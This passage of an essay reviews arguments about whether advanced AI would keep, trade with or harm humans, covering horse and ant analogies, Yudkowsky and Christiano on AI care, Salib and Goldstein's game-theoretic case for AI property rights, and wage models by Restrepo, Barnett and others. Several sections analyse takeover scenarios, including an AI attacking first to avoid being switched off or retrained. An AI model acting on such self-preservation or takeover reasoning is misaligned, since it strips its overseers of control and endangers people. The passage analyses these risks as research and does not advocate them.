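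Yudkowsky and Soares add that the fall would have been steeper if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. This is a good argument against relying on niche demand, because riding horses survive for the same reason plow horses once did, which is that nobody has built a better substitute.

They also write of a massive upsurge in death among horses, but the population figures don't establish that. Horses rarely live beyond 30, and the American decline took nearly 50 years, so owners could have caused all of it just by breeding fewer foals. The difference between more deaths and fewer births would matter a great deal to people, although a population that shrinks because someone else controls its births is hardly a success either.

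The comparison between horses and people is weak in several places. Many people own land, houses or shares, and unlike horses, they could live on what these earn even if nobody would pay for their work. People can also vote to tax the owners of machines and share out the money. And while horses had no part in building cars, people are building AI and can still decide how to build it and whether to continue.

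These are real advantages, but ownership and votes help only while someone enforces them. If people and their governments keep control of AI, the horse comparison is misleading, because people are then in the position of the horses' owners as well as the horses. The comparison fits much better if AI becomes powerful enough to ignore property and elections. Even then, people would differ from horses, which could never negotiate. Horses did not choose to work for people and could not have refused, so what happened to them is no evidence about how a stronger party treats a weaker one that can make and keep agreements.

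### Ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace disagrees with them about the reason. She thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, not because they are weak or have nothing to offer.

Grace's evidence is a rough estimate of what an ant colony would cost and what it could do. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar. Grace allows $5 a day to give the ants a reason to stop foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a small animal in a few weeks. If that means a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the ants could clean its floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. Cleaning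 is also one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people, and they would be worth more inside pipes and walls.

The numbers are guesses, but they could be wrong by a factor of several without changing the result. The larger weakness is that the estimate includes the ants' pay but leaves out most of the cost of dealing with them, such as keeping them out of the food. Grace also acknowledges that ants may lack more than language. They may not have the concepts to understand a job, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier.

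People can also benefit from animals without communicating with them. Grace mentions that farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400, and beekeepers house bees that make honey and pollinate crops. But this works only when the animals naturally do what people want.

An AI could talk to us, so it would not face the obstacle that Grace identifies. In terms of the condition above, talking lowers $c$ but doesn't raise $v$, and Grace concedes that we may compare badly with ants on $v$. Ants can do many things that people can't, such as repairing a crack inside a pipe, whereas at some point there may be nothing that people can do and AI systems can't. She replies that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep a range of niche uses for a while. That seems right, but it gives people no assurance about what happens once AI systems can fill those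 niches too.

### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

Whether a stronger party keeps a weaker one depends on what the weaker party's resources are worth. Some people therefore find hope in how small Earth is, arguing that a superintelligence with a whole solar system available would not need our planet.

Yudkowsky responds by comparing Earth's sunlight to a small gift from a billionaire. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of its energy. The same fraction of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault might not give you $77 even though he wouldn't notice the loss, and an AI likewise might not leave the gap for Earth.

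You could instead try to sell him a cookie for $77, but he would buy it only if he valued it that highly and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Likewise, people could pay for their sunlight only if they used it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it directly.

Several readers pointed out that Arnault gives money to charity. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he cares about, so the size of his fortune explains very little about whether any particular person gets $77. This is a convincing reply to the argument from the size of the solar system, because an AI that is completely indifferent to people has no reason to accept even a tiny loss for them.

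But if the loss is tiny, a tiny amount of care can outweigh it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known version of this reply. He argues that people together devote far more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. A millionth of Arnault's fortune is $170,000, more than 2,000 times the price of the sunlight. An AI could care about us much less than we care about animals and still leave Earth alone.

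Christiano gives several reasons to think that an AI might care this much. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and they care this much. A mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a little kindness, and a little kindness takes so few resources that training would hardly weed it out. AI systems also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward the systems for seeming kind.

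Soares replies that there are many ways to care about a weaker creature, and most of them wouldn't give people a future they'd want. An AI might grant people's wishes literally, with disastrous results for all but the most careful. Or it might prefer to remake people into something it liked better. Soares suspects that we would do something similar if we met a young alien civilization, and would want to teach it friendship before giving it what it asked for.

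The $77 price applies to an AI that already has the whole Sun at its disposal. An AI that has just taken control would have all its mines, power stations and factories on Earth, so leaving Earth to people could mean giving up most of what it had. Slight care for people might therefore be far too little to protect them at the start, even if it would be enough later. Christiano himself still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, through conflict or rapid industrial growth, at about 50 percent.

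### Property and contracts for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for a way to keep the peace with AIs that don't care about people. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They have in mind AIs of very roughly human ability, which might win a war against people but would run a serious risk of losing.

Under current law, an AI is somebody's property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with the invented payoffs below, where the first number in each pair is the payoff for humans.

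| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side is peaceful (5,000 instead of 3,000) or attacks (1,000 instead of 0). So both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful.

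A treaty would not solve the problem, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each deal brings both sides 3 points, and they can keep making deals indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has more than the 5,000 points it could get by attacking.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
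|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People trade** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

With these rights in place, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack. The rights therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it. This is why Salib and Goldstein favor granting them early, while AIs are still weak. People would then be giving up something they could have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

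The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say that dropping this assumption would in general just mean that more deals were needed. If each deal counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, both sides would have to value a gain a year from now at more than about 80 percent of the same gain today. An AI that expected to be replaced within months could not meet that standard, though patient parties could.

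Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade and peace go together. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could easily replace the other. Colonists in North America traded with Native Americans on a large scale for furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts at times accepted wampum, Native American shell beads, as legal currency. Settlers still took most of the land because they wanted it more than the profits from trade.

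### What happens as human work loses value

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to sell. Suppose an AI expects all its future trade with people to bring it only 2,000 points, while attacking them would bring it 5,000 if they didn't fight. It would then prefer to attack. People might still gain enormously from trade, but they can see the attack coming, and fighting brings them 1,000 instead of 0. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, as they would have without the rights.

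This could happen even after a long, profitable peace. The model sets an attacker's total at 5,000 whenever the attack comes, as if its earlier gains disappeared. A real AI would keep what it had earned and consider only the trade still to come. People would therefore always need a long future of trade ahead of them, and an AI that could predict when their work would become worthless would have a reason to attack before then.

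The destruction a war would cause might still deter an AI from attacking people. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 percent, it could expect 76 percent from war and people only 4 percent. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it might leave people with little more than 4 percent. To keep war destructive, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were about to lose, which would hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people.

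Property rights could improve an AI's chances of winning a war, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them the right to copy themselves. They also argue that without rights, war would come almost at once, so at worst, rights would delay the war and make it more destructive. This argument depends on the first table being right, and they acknowledge that the starting situation might not be a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AIs would have left each other alone anyway, the rights might only enrich a possible enemy.

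In their account, how long human work keeps its value depends on what the AI is short of. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that does every job better than people. If it is short of energy, it has no use for human workers, who need energy to live and do less with it. It would do best to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If it is short of computer chips, it might hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need those chips to live. Each hour of human work would free computing time for finding primes, and the AI could give them things it had plenty of in return, such as energy or vaccine formulas.

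Salib and Goldstein add that people could be safer if AI were more powerful. A more capable AI might, for example, build fusion reactors and end its shortage of energy. Its computing time would also be worth more, so it would gain more by leaving routine work to people.

This is the most promising version of the argument from trade, and it does not require people to be better than the AI at anything. But an AI short of chips will want to make more of them. Chip factories and data centers need land, materials and a great deal of power, so the AI could still compete with people for the resources that keep them alive, even if people don't compete with it for chips.

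## Human wages in an economy where computers can do all work

Salib and Goldstein's prime-hunting AI hires people because computing time is scarce and human work saves some of it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo applies the same idea to wages in a market economy where people own the computers and employers can either hire someone or run an AI. He concludes that people would still earn wages, higher on average than before, but that wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of total income.

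### Which work the computers take over

In Restrepo's model, people and computers can each do any kind of work. The amount of work of kind $i$ that gets done is

$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the number of people doing the work, $Q_i$ is the compute (computing power) used for it, and $\alpha_i$ is the compute it takes to replace one person. For physical work, compute includes the energy to run machines. Total output depends on all the $X_i$ and has constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

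Restrepo makes two large assumptions. The first is that AGI arrives, so that every $\alpha_i$ becomes finite and settles at some positive level. The second is that total compute grows without limit.

Restrepo assumes that computers can do all work, including work valued for its "human touch", such as therapy. He argues that an AI as good as the world's best therapists, available at any hour and never tired, could make up for not being human, so the human touch only raises the cost of replacement. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, doubt that this applies to sport, where people pay to watch human struggle. They add that Restrepo could relax the assumption and keep most of the results, because the economy can grow without limit as long as computers can do enough of the work.

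Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing unless that work expands or becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and without its price rising indefinitely. Restrepo suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

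Computers eventually do at least some of every type of bottleneck work. If people alone did one type, its value would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, and would at some point exceed the cost of doing it with compute. The value of supplementary work may stop rising before it reaches the cost of doing that work with compute, so some types may still be done only by people.

This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, and a small example helps to show why it doesn't. Imagine a village of 50 cooks and 50 builders, each of whom does one unit of work a day. Its daily output, in baskets of goods, is

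$$Y = 2\sqrt{X_{\text{cooking}} \times X_{\text{building}}}.$$

Without computers, the village produces 100 baskets a day and each person earns one. Suppose it takes 1 unit of compute to replace a cook and 4 to replace a builder. People's comparative advantage is then in building, where each of them saves more compute, but the village produces far more if computers build too. With a million units of compute, it produces about 500,000 baskets a day if computers do both jobs, compared with 20,000 if all 100 people build and the computers only cook.

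A hundred people can't build enough to match that much cooking. Comparative advantage still determines which job they should take, but the larger party may keep doing some of that job itself, as Freedonia did with hot dogs in the earlier example.

### From compute saved to wages

The wage formula is easiest to derive if all work is a bottleneck, so that computers do some of every kind. A person doing work $i$ is then exactly as useful as $\alpha_i$ extra units of compute. Let $E_i = Q_i + \alpha_i L_i$ be the total input to that work, measured in compute. Then $X_i = E_i/\alpha_i$, which depends only on the total $E_i$ and not on how it is split between people and computers.

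If $Q$ is total compute, the economy has $Q + \sum_i \alpha_i L_i$ units to divide among the different kinds of work. Constant returns to scale mean that doubling this total doubles output, so

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_i \alpha_i L_i\right),$$

where $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. People and computers now simply add to each other's output. Before AGI, each typically made the other more productive.

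In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output, which is the value of the compute they save:

$$w_i = A\,\alpha_i.$$

Someone who can do several jobs should choose the one that saves the most compute.

In the village, a unit of compute put to its best use produces half a basket, so $A$ is 0.5. A cook therefore earns 0.5 baskets a day and a builder earns 2.

| Units of compute | Daily output | Total wages | Labor's share |
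|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 625 | 125 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,125 | 125 | 0.025% |

Average pay is 25 percent higher than before the computers came, though cooks earn half as much as they did. Once computers do both jobs, adding compute doesn't change anyone's wage, and all the growth goes to the owners of the computers. In the last row, output would fall by only 0.025 percent if the whole village stopped working, which is what Restrepo's title refers to.

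Pay wouldn't keep rising forever in jobs that computers don't do, either. In Restrepo's model, people keep supplementary work because it pays less than the cost of the compute that could replace it. If it paid more, employers would switch to computers.

### Labor's share of income

The same formula limits labor's share of income. If $H$ is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, the share can be at most

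$$\frac{H}{Q + H}.$$

Restrepo measures $H$ by the computing power of human brains, for which he cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second. Eight billion people would then supply between $8\times10^{25}$ and $8\times10^{27}$ operations per second. If the world's computers performed $10^{28}$ operations per second, labor's share could be at most 0.8 percent on the low estimate and 44 percent on the high one. At $10^{54}$ operations per second, which Restrepo cites as a possible long-run figure, the share would be below one part in $10^{26}$ on either estimate.

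Restrepo puts the world's present capacity at about $10^{21}$, so reaching $10^{28}$ would require a ten-million-fold increase. Capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that rate the increase would take about 63 years. It could take longer, since Thompson and colleagues report that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. The kinds of chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. However, an AI may need far less compute than a whole brain to do a particular job, as a pocket calculator does for sums. That would make $H$ smaller and labor's share lower.

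Wages don't necessarily fall when labor's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the US share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. It estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages, though wages could still fall in some sectors.

Labor's share of income might not vanish if people still care who did the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a mild preference for human work, in a narrow range of goods, could keep the share high. The supply of machines can keep growing, while the population limits the number of human workers. If each doubling in the supply of machine-made goods cuts the value of one more by more than half, all those goods together become worth less relative to a human performance that nobody can mass-produce. Restrepo rules this out by assuming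 that enough compute can replace anyone. The audience for human chess suggests that this assumption is too strong for some work, but it's unclear how much of their income people would spend on such work.

### When wages could fall

Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up worse off than before AGI. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved into a zone without AI and produced things the old way, then with constant returns to scale they would produce as much per head as workers earned before AGI. But a competitive economy already makes the best use of everyone, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been adding, and earning, at least that much before they moved.

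The argument compares AGI with an economy that has no computers, but most of today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Thompson and colleagues doubt that going from partial to full automation would help workers, and the village example shows how it could hurt them. When the village has 1,000 units of compute and AI can cook but not build, builders are scarce and earn about 4.6 baskets a day, cooks earn about 0.2, and wages total 240. When AI learns to build too, output rises from 458 baskets to 625, but builders' pay falls to 2 and total wages fall to 125.

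Restrepo's own analysis includes this kind of drop. If AI's abilities limit automation, a worker's pay falls suddenly when AI masters the last task that only people with that worker's skills could do. If compute is the limit, wages change gradually and their total keeps rising.

The assumption that the compute needed to replace a worker settles at a positive level also matters. If the compute needed to replace cooks and builders halves, each unit of compute also produces twice as much, so wages stay the same. A worker's wage falls when the compute needed to replace them falls relative to that for other workers. If replacing a cook took 0.01 units of compute and replacing a builder still took 4, a cook would earn 0.05 baskets a day and a builder would earn 20.

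The cost presumably never reaches zero, since any computation uses some resources. But Restrepo's result guarantees only a positive wage, which can still be too low to live on.

### Land and the price of food

Restrepo's argument about a zone without AI also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. If data centers and solar farms outbid farmers for land, food may become so expensive that workers can buy very little of it, even if their wages buy plenty of computing.

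Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, makes this the center of his argument that wages could fall below subsistence, the least a person can live on. He uses a standard formula for output, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

$$Y = Z L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a+b+c=1.$$

$L$ is labor, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, $W$ is land and $Z$ is the level of technology. The wage is the output that one more worker adds:

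$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = aZL^{a-1}K^bW^c.$$

An AGI that can do everything a person can do counts as additional labor. If labor and capital both grow by a factor $k$ while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of $k^{-c}$. For example, if $c$ is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages unless technology improves.

Technology would only have to double to make up for that, which seems easy for an economy with a thousand times as many minds working on it. So Barnett thinks wages may rise for many years after AGI. But he argues that innovation must slow down eventually. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year, after 30,000 years it would have multiplied by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, each further expansion lowers wages.

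In an economy with only human workers, subsistence sets a floor for wages. If pay drops below it, workers die, and the shortage pushes pay back up. AGIs remove this floor because they can keep working for whatever it costs to run them, which may be less than it costs to feed a person.

Wages could also fall much sooner if AGIs multiply faster than the equipment they work with. Barnett notes that the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would take a huge effort. But AGIs could speed up construction and research, so he considers the short-run effect uncertain.

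He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds don't follow from the formula alone, because they also depend on when AGI arrives and how fast it spreads. The argument about land is strong over the very long run but weaker over 20 years, because land and other natural resources earn only a small share of income today, and $c$ is land's share. But the formula assumes that $c$ stays constant however scarce land becomes. If nothing can substitute for land, $c$ would rise and wages would fall faster.

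Restrepo responds to this kind of worry by arguing that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total of wages and income from land would not fall. A farmer who owns the farm might therefore make up for lower wages with income from the land, but a tenant would have no land income to fall back on.

### Workers who can't afford tools

Wages can fall even if land never becomes scarce, because most people need equipment to do their work. Suppose a person can harvest 100 sacks of potatoes a day with a tractor and 5 by hand, while an AI with the same tractor harvests 300. The person would pay at most 95 sacks a day to rent the tractor. The AI's owner can pay nearly 300 after covering the cost of running the AI, so the AI gets the tractor and the person digs by hand. Making more tractors doesn't help if companies can make AIs just as quickly to drive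 them.

The economist Philip Trammell gives a formal version of this argument in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. A simplified version of his model is

$$Y = RK_1 + T\sqrt{K_2L}.$$

$K_1$ is capital that produces things without people and $K_2$ is the tools that people use. $R$ and $T$ measure how good the technology is in each case. Investors move capital between the two until the last unit earns the same in both, which leaves each worker with $T^2/4R^2$ units of tools and a wage of

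$$w = \frac{T^2}{4R}.$$

If robots become ten times as productive and people's tools don't improve, wages fall to a tenth. The total amount of capital doesn't appear in the formula, so accumulating more won't raise wages. But if robots and people's tools both become twice as good, wages double.

So wages depend on how fast AI improves the tools people use compared with machines that don't need people. In this simplified version, $T$ has to grow at least half as fast as $R$ to keep wages from falling. It's unclear whether it will. AI companies have strong reasons to improve $R$, but better materials, software and medicine would also help people at work.

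Constant returns to scale don't protect wages here, because Restrepo's zone without AI would need tools as well as workers, and would have to match what robot owners would pay for those tools. People who own the tools would gain from the higher prices. According to *Four scenarios of job reducing AI*, everyone else would find only work that takes a lot of labor and little capital, "a very slim set of jobs".

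### The argument from limited compute

The best-known optimistic argument comes from the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that people could keep good jobs because compute will always be limited. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value when used for an hour of a doctor's work, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering, so it should be used for that and the human doctor should see the patient.

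This explains why the doctor has a job, but not why it pays well, since an employer would lose money by paying more than $200. Smith answers that AI would make people so rich that they'd be willing to spend $2,000 on an appointment. But they wouldn't pay a human that much if AI offered the same thing for less. If an AI appointment is worth five times as much as a human one, an AI could presumably match the human with a fifth of the compute, which would cost $400. The human could then charge at most $400, unless compute becomes more expensive.

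Smith argues that as AI makes society richer, demand for AI's best uses will grow, and the opportunity cost of using it for anything else will rise without limit. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute instead levels off, and it falls toward that level if compute is what limits automation. Both predict that people will have work. But for wages to keep rising with society's wealth, as Smith hopes, demand for the best uses of AI would have to outgrow the supply of compute indefinitely. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be* gives a reason to doubt that this will happen. Compute limits the replacement of workers only if many extremely valuable tasks take an enormous amount of it, and the compute needed for any given task has been falling quickly.

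Smith acknowledges that his argument would fail if AI's owners bid up the price of energy, which people need to live, unlike compute, until people couldn't afford fuel or food. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, his interviewer suggests that the best use of resources might be to build more chip factories instead of employing people, and Smith replies that this depends on the technology. Elsewhere he points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that energy isn't the main obstacle to making compute. That is a fair point about the present, but compute has grown enormously despite rising factory costs.

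When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible. He now presents it as an argument for laws that keep data centers from taking too much energy and land. Such laws would make his case for continued employment much stronger, though the most a human could charge would still depend on the price of compute.

### How much freelance work AI can do

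All these arguments assume an AI that can do any job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how close current AI is to that. It tests AI on 240 freelance projects, such as designing a building, animating a video or analyzing data, which professionals had already completed in a median of 11.5 hours. The AI gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results, and the AI succeeds if a majority judge that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

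In October 2025 the best AI succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly on cheaper projects and together accounted for only 1.2 percent of the total value. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

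That is a remarkable rise in nine months, but even a score of 100 percent would not show that Restrepo's assumption holds. The index leaves out physical work, teamwork and work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. In Restrepo's terms, a success shows that the replacement cost for a project is finite. The success rate doesn't show whether the AI was cheaper than the freelancer, though Mazeika and colleagues track that separately.

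### Living on something other than wages

Barnett says his forecast is about wages, not welfare, since people, unlike horses, can have other income. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

A tax on the owners of computers could give people much more than they earn in wages. In the village with a million units of compute, the owners receive 500,000 baskets a day. A 1 percent tax on that income, shared equally among the 100 villagers, would give each of them 50 baskets a day, 40 times the average wage. But villagers whose work no longer mattered might have less power to insist on such a tax.

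## What AI systems need from people: data, checking and upkeep

Unlike the computers in Restrepo's village, which need nothing from the villagers, real AI systems still rely on people to supply their training data, check much of their output, and build and repair the machines they run on. How long people stay useful to AI depends partly on how soon something else can do these jobs.

### Paying experts to write lessons

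A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Its developers then train it on sample answers and ratings from paid workers. This training made chatbots fluent, but they often sounded smarter than they were.

AI companies can test code by running it, but they have no similar test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so they pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on these workers, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her job because of ChatGPT. She joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data, where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours. The project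 stopped two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was over.

Nobody publishes reliable totals for this spending. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that it exceeded $10 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. The business has grown since. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, now earns revenue from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January.

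Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 percent of that came from companies that build general-purpose AI models, and about two thirds went to contractors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, which would put their average pay at about $500 a week each. Some earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October.

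### What happens when models learn from models

AI companies could save this money by training models on text that other models had written, but models don't learn as well from it. The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size to train the next model, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages. Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse.

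Part of the cause is chance. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a certain rare bird, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the bird. If so, the next model, trained on those sentences, never learns that the bird exists, and neither do the models after it. Rare things disappear first, and the output becomes more uniform with each generation.

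But in the same study, performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that when a model's output replaced the earlier data, the next model's errors increased. When the researchers instead added the output to all the earlier data, their language models did as well as before or better, while image models still got worse, but much more slowly.

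They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. In round $i$, the new data makes up only $1/i$ of the total, so it adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first round did. However many rounds there are, the total error stays below

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times the error of the first model. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit.

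Later work mostly agrees that real data prevents model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable for models that train only on synthetic (model-generated) data, and cites proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. But stable training doesn't guarantee improvement, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from getting better.

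In practice, the kind of synthetic data matters a lot. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports no sign of harm from one round of training on natural text mixed with text rephrased by a model, but some signs of collapse with textbook-style passages written by a model.

None of this shows that AI will always need living people to write for it. Companies can keep mixing the text they have already collected into their training data. They need fresh data to keep up with a changing world, but an AI could collect much of that itself with cameras, instruments and experiments.

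Good checking can also replace fresh data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without checking, but became sharper when a verifier removed the poor ones each time. However, in the linear model that Yi and colleagues analyze, the learner's estimates end up matching the verifier's, including any mistakes.

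The verifier can be a person or a better model. The best model has no better model to learn from, so it seems to need people unless a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion can check its work.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Go has such a test, because the rules determine who won. The original AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It overtook the original after 36 hours, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and beat an earlier version 100–0, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

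*Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) objects that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, since its programmers supplied the rules and a way of representing the board. The objection is fair, but the programmers had to supply these only once. The method also no longer requires a huge laboratory. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program from scratch to about AlphaGo's level in five months, using seven graphics processors.

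Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied self-play to language models. One model both sets and solves programming problems, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the others. To keep the problems at a useful level, the model earns a reward for setting them that depends on $s$, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

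$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem that it solves once in eight attempts earns 7/8. One that it always or never solves earns nothing.

After this training, two versions of a mid-sized model gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although they had practiced only on code. The method also beat earlier ones that used tens of thousands of examples chosen by people. The "zero" in the name is a little misleading, because the models had learned from human text before the self-play began.

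*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that head start as well by starting with two untrained networks. One wrote short computer programs, and the other learned to predict the programs' output. The first received a larger reward when its programs extended what the second was already learning. Neither trained on natural data, yet the second steadily improved at predicting real text, images and music.

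To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues suggest that a model's prediction error has the form

$$\text{error} = e + aN^{-\alpha} + bF^{-\beta} + cU^{-\gamma}.$$

$N$ is the size of the model, $F$ is its exposure to facts about a particular world, and $U$ is its exposure to universal patterns, such as repetition and nesting. As all three grow, the error falls toward a minimum, $e$. Self-play can keep increasing $U$ but adds nothing to $F$, so it could never teach a model the capital of France. The experiment also used tiny models, with fewer than 25 million adjustable numbers, so it's unclear how much the method would help a large one.

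Self-play is harder to use when answers can't be checked automatically. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play research still covers code, which can be tested by running it, and mathematics, where computers can now check proofs. It extends self-play to detecting a model's false statements. *G-Zero* (2026) extends it to open-ended writing, but warns that models' own output still needs careful filtering to avoid collapse.

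By late 2026, AI can do without new human examples in a few important fields, while companies spend more than ever on human examples in the others. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that demand for specialist knowledge "compounds" as models improve. This is not a neutral forecast, because Foody runs Mercor and was announcing that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

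Rising demand could also come from a one-time rush to write down each profession's standards, since a good checklist for contracts can be used to grade any number of them. Mercor is preparing for a change. In July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, which builds simulated software environments where an AI can learn by completing tasks. According to 茄子, some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in some areas.

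### The economics of checking

An expert who no longer has anything to teach a model might still be paid to check its work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu sort the future of work into four zones based on two costs. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper and AI learns more, while the cost of checking the result falls slowly because checking takes human time and experience.

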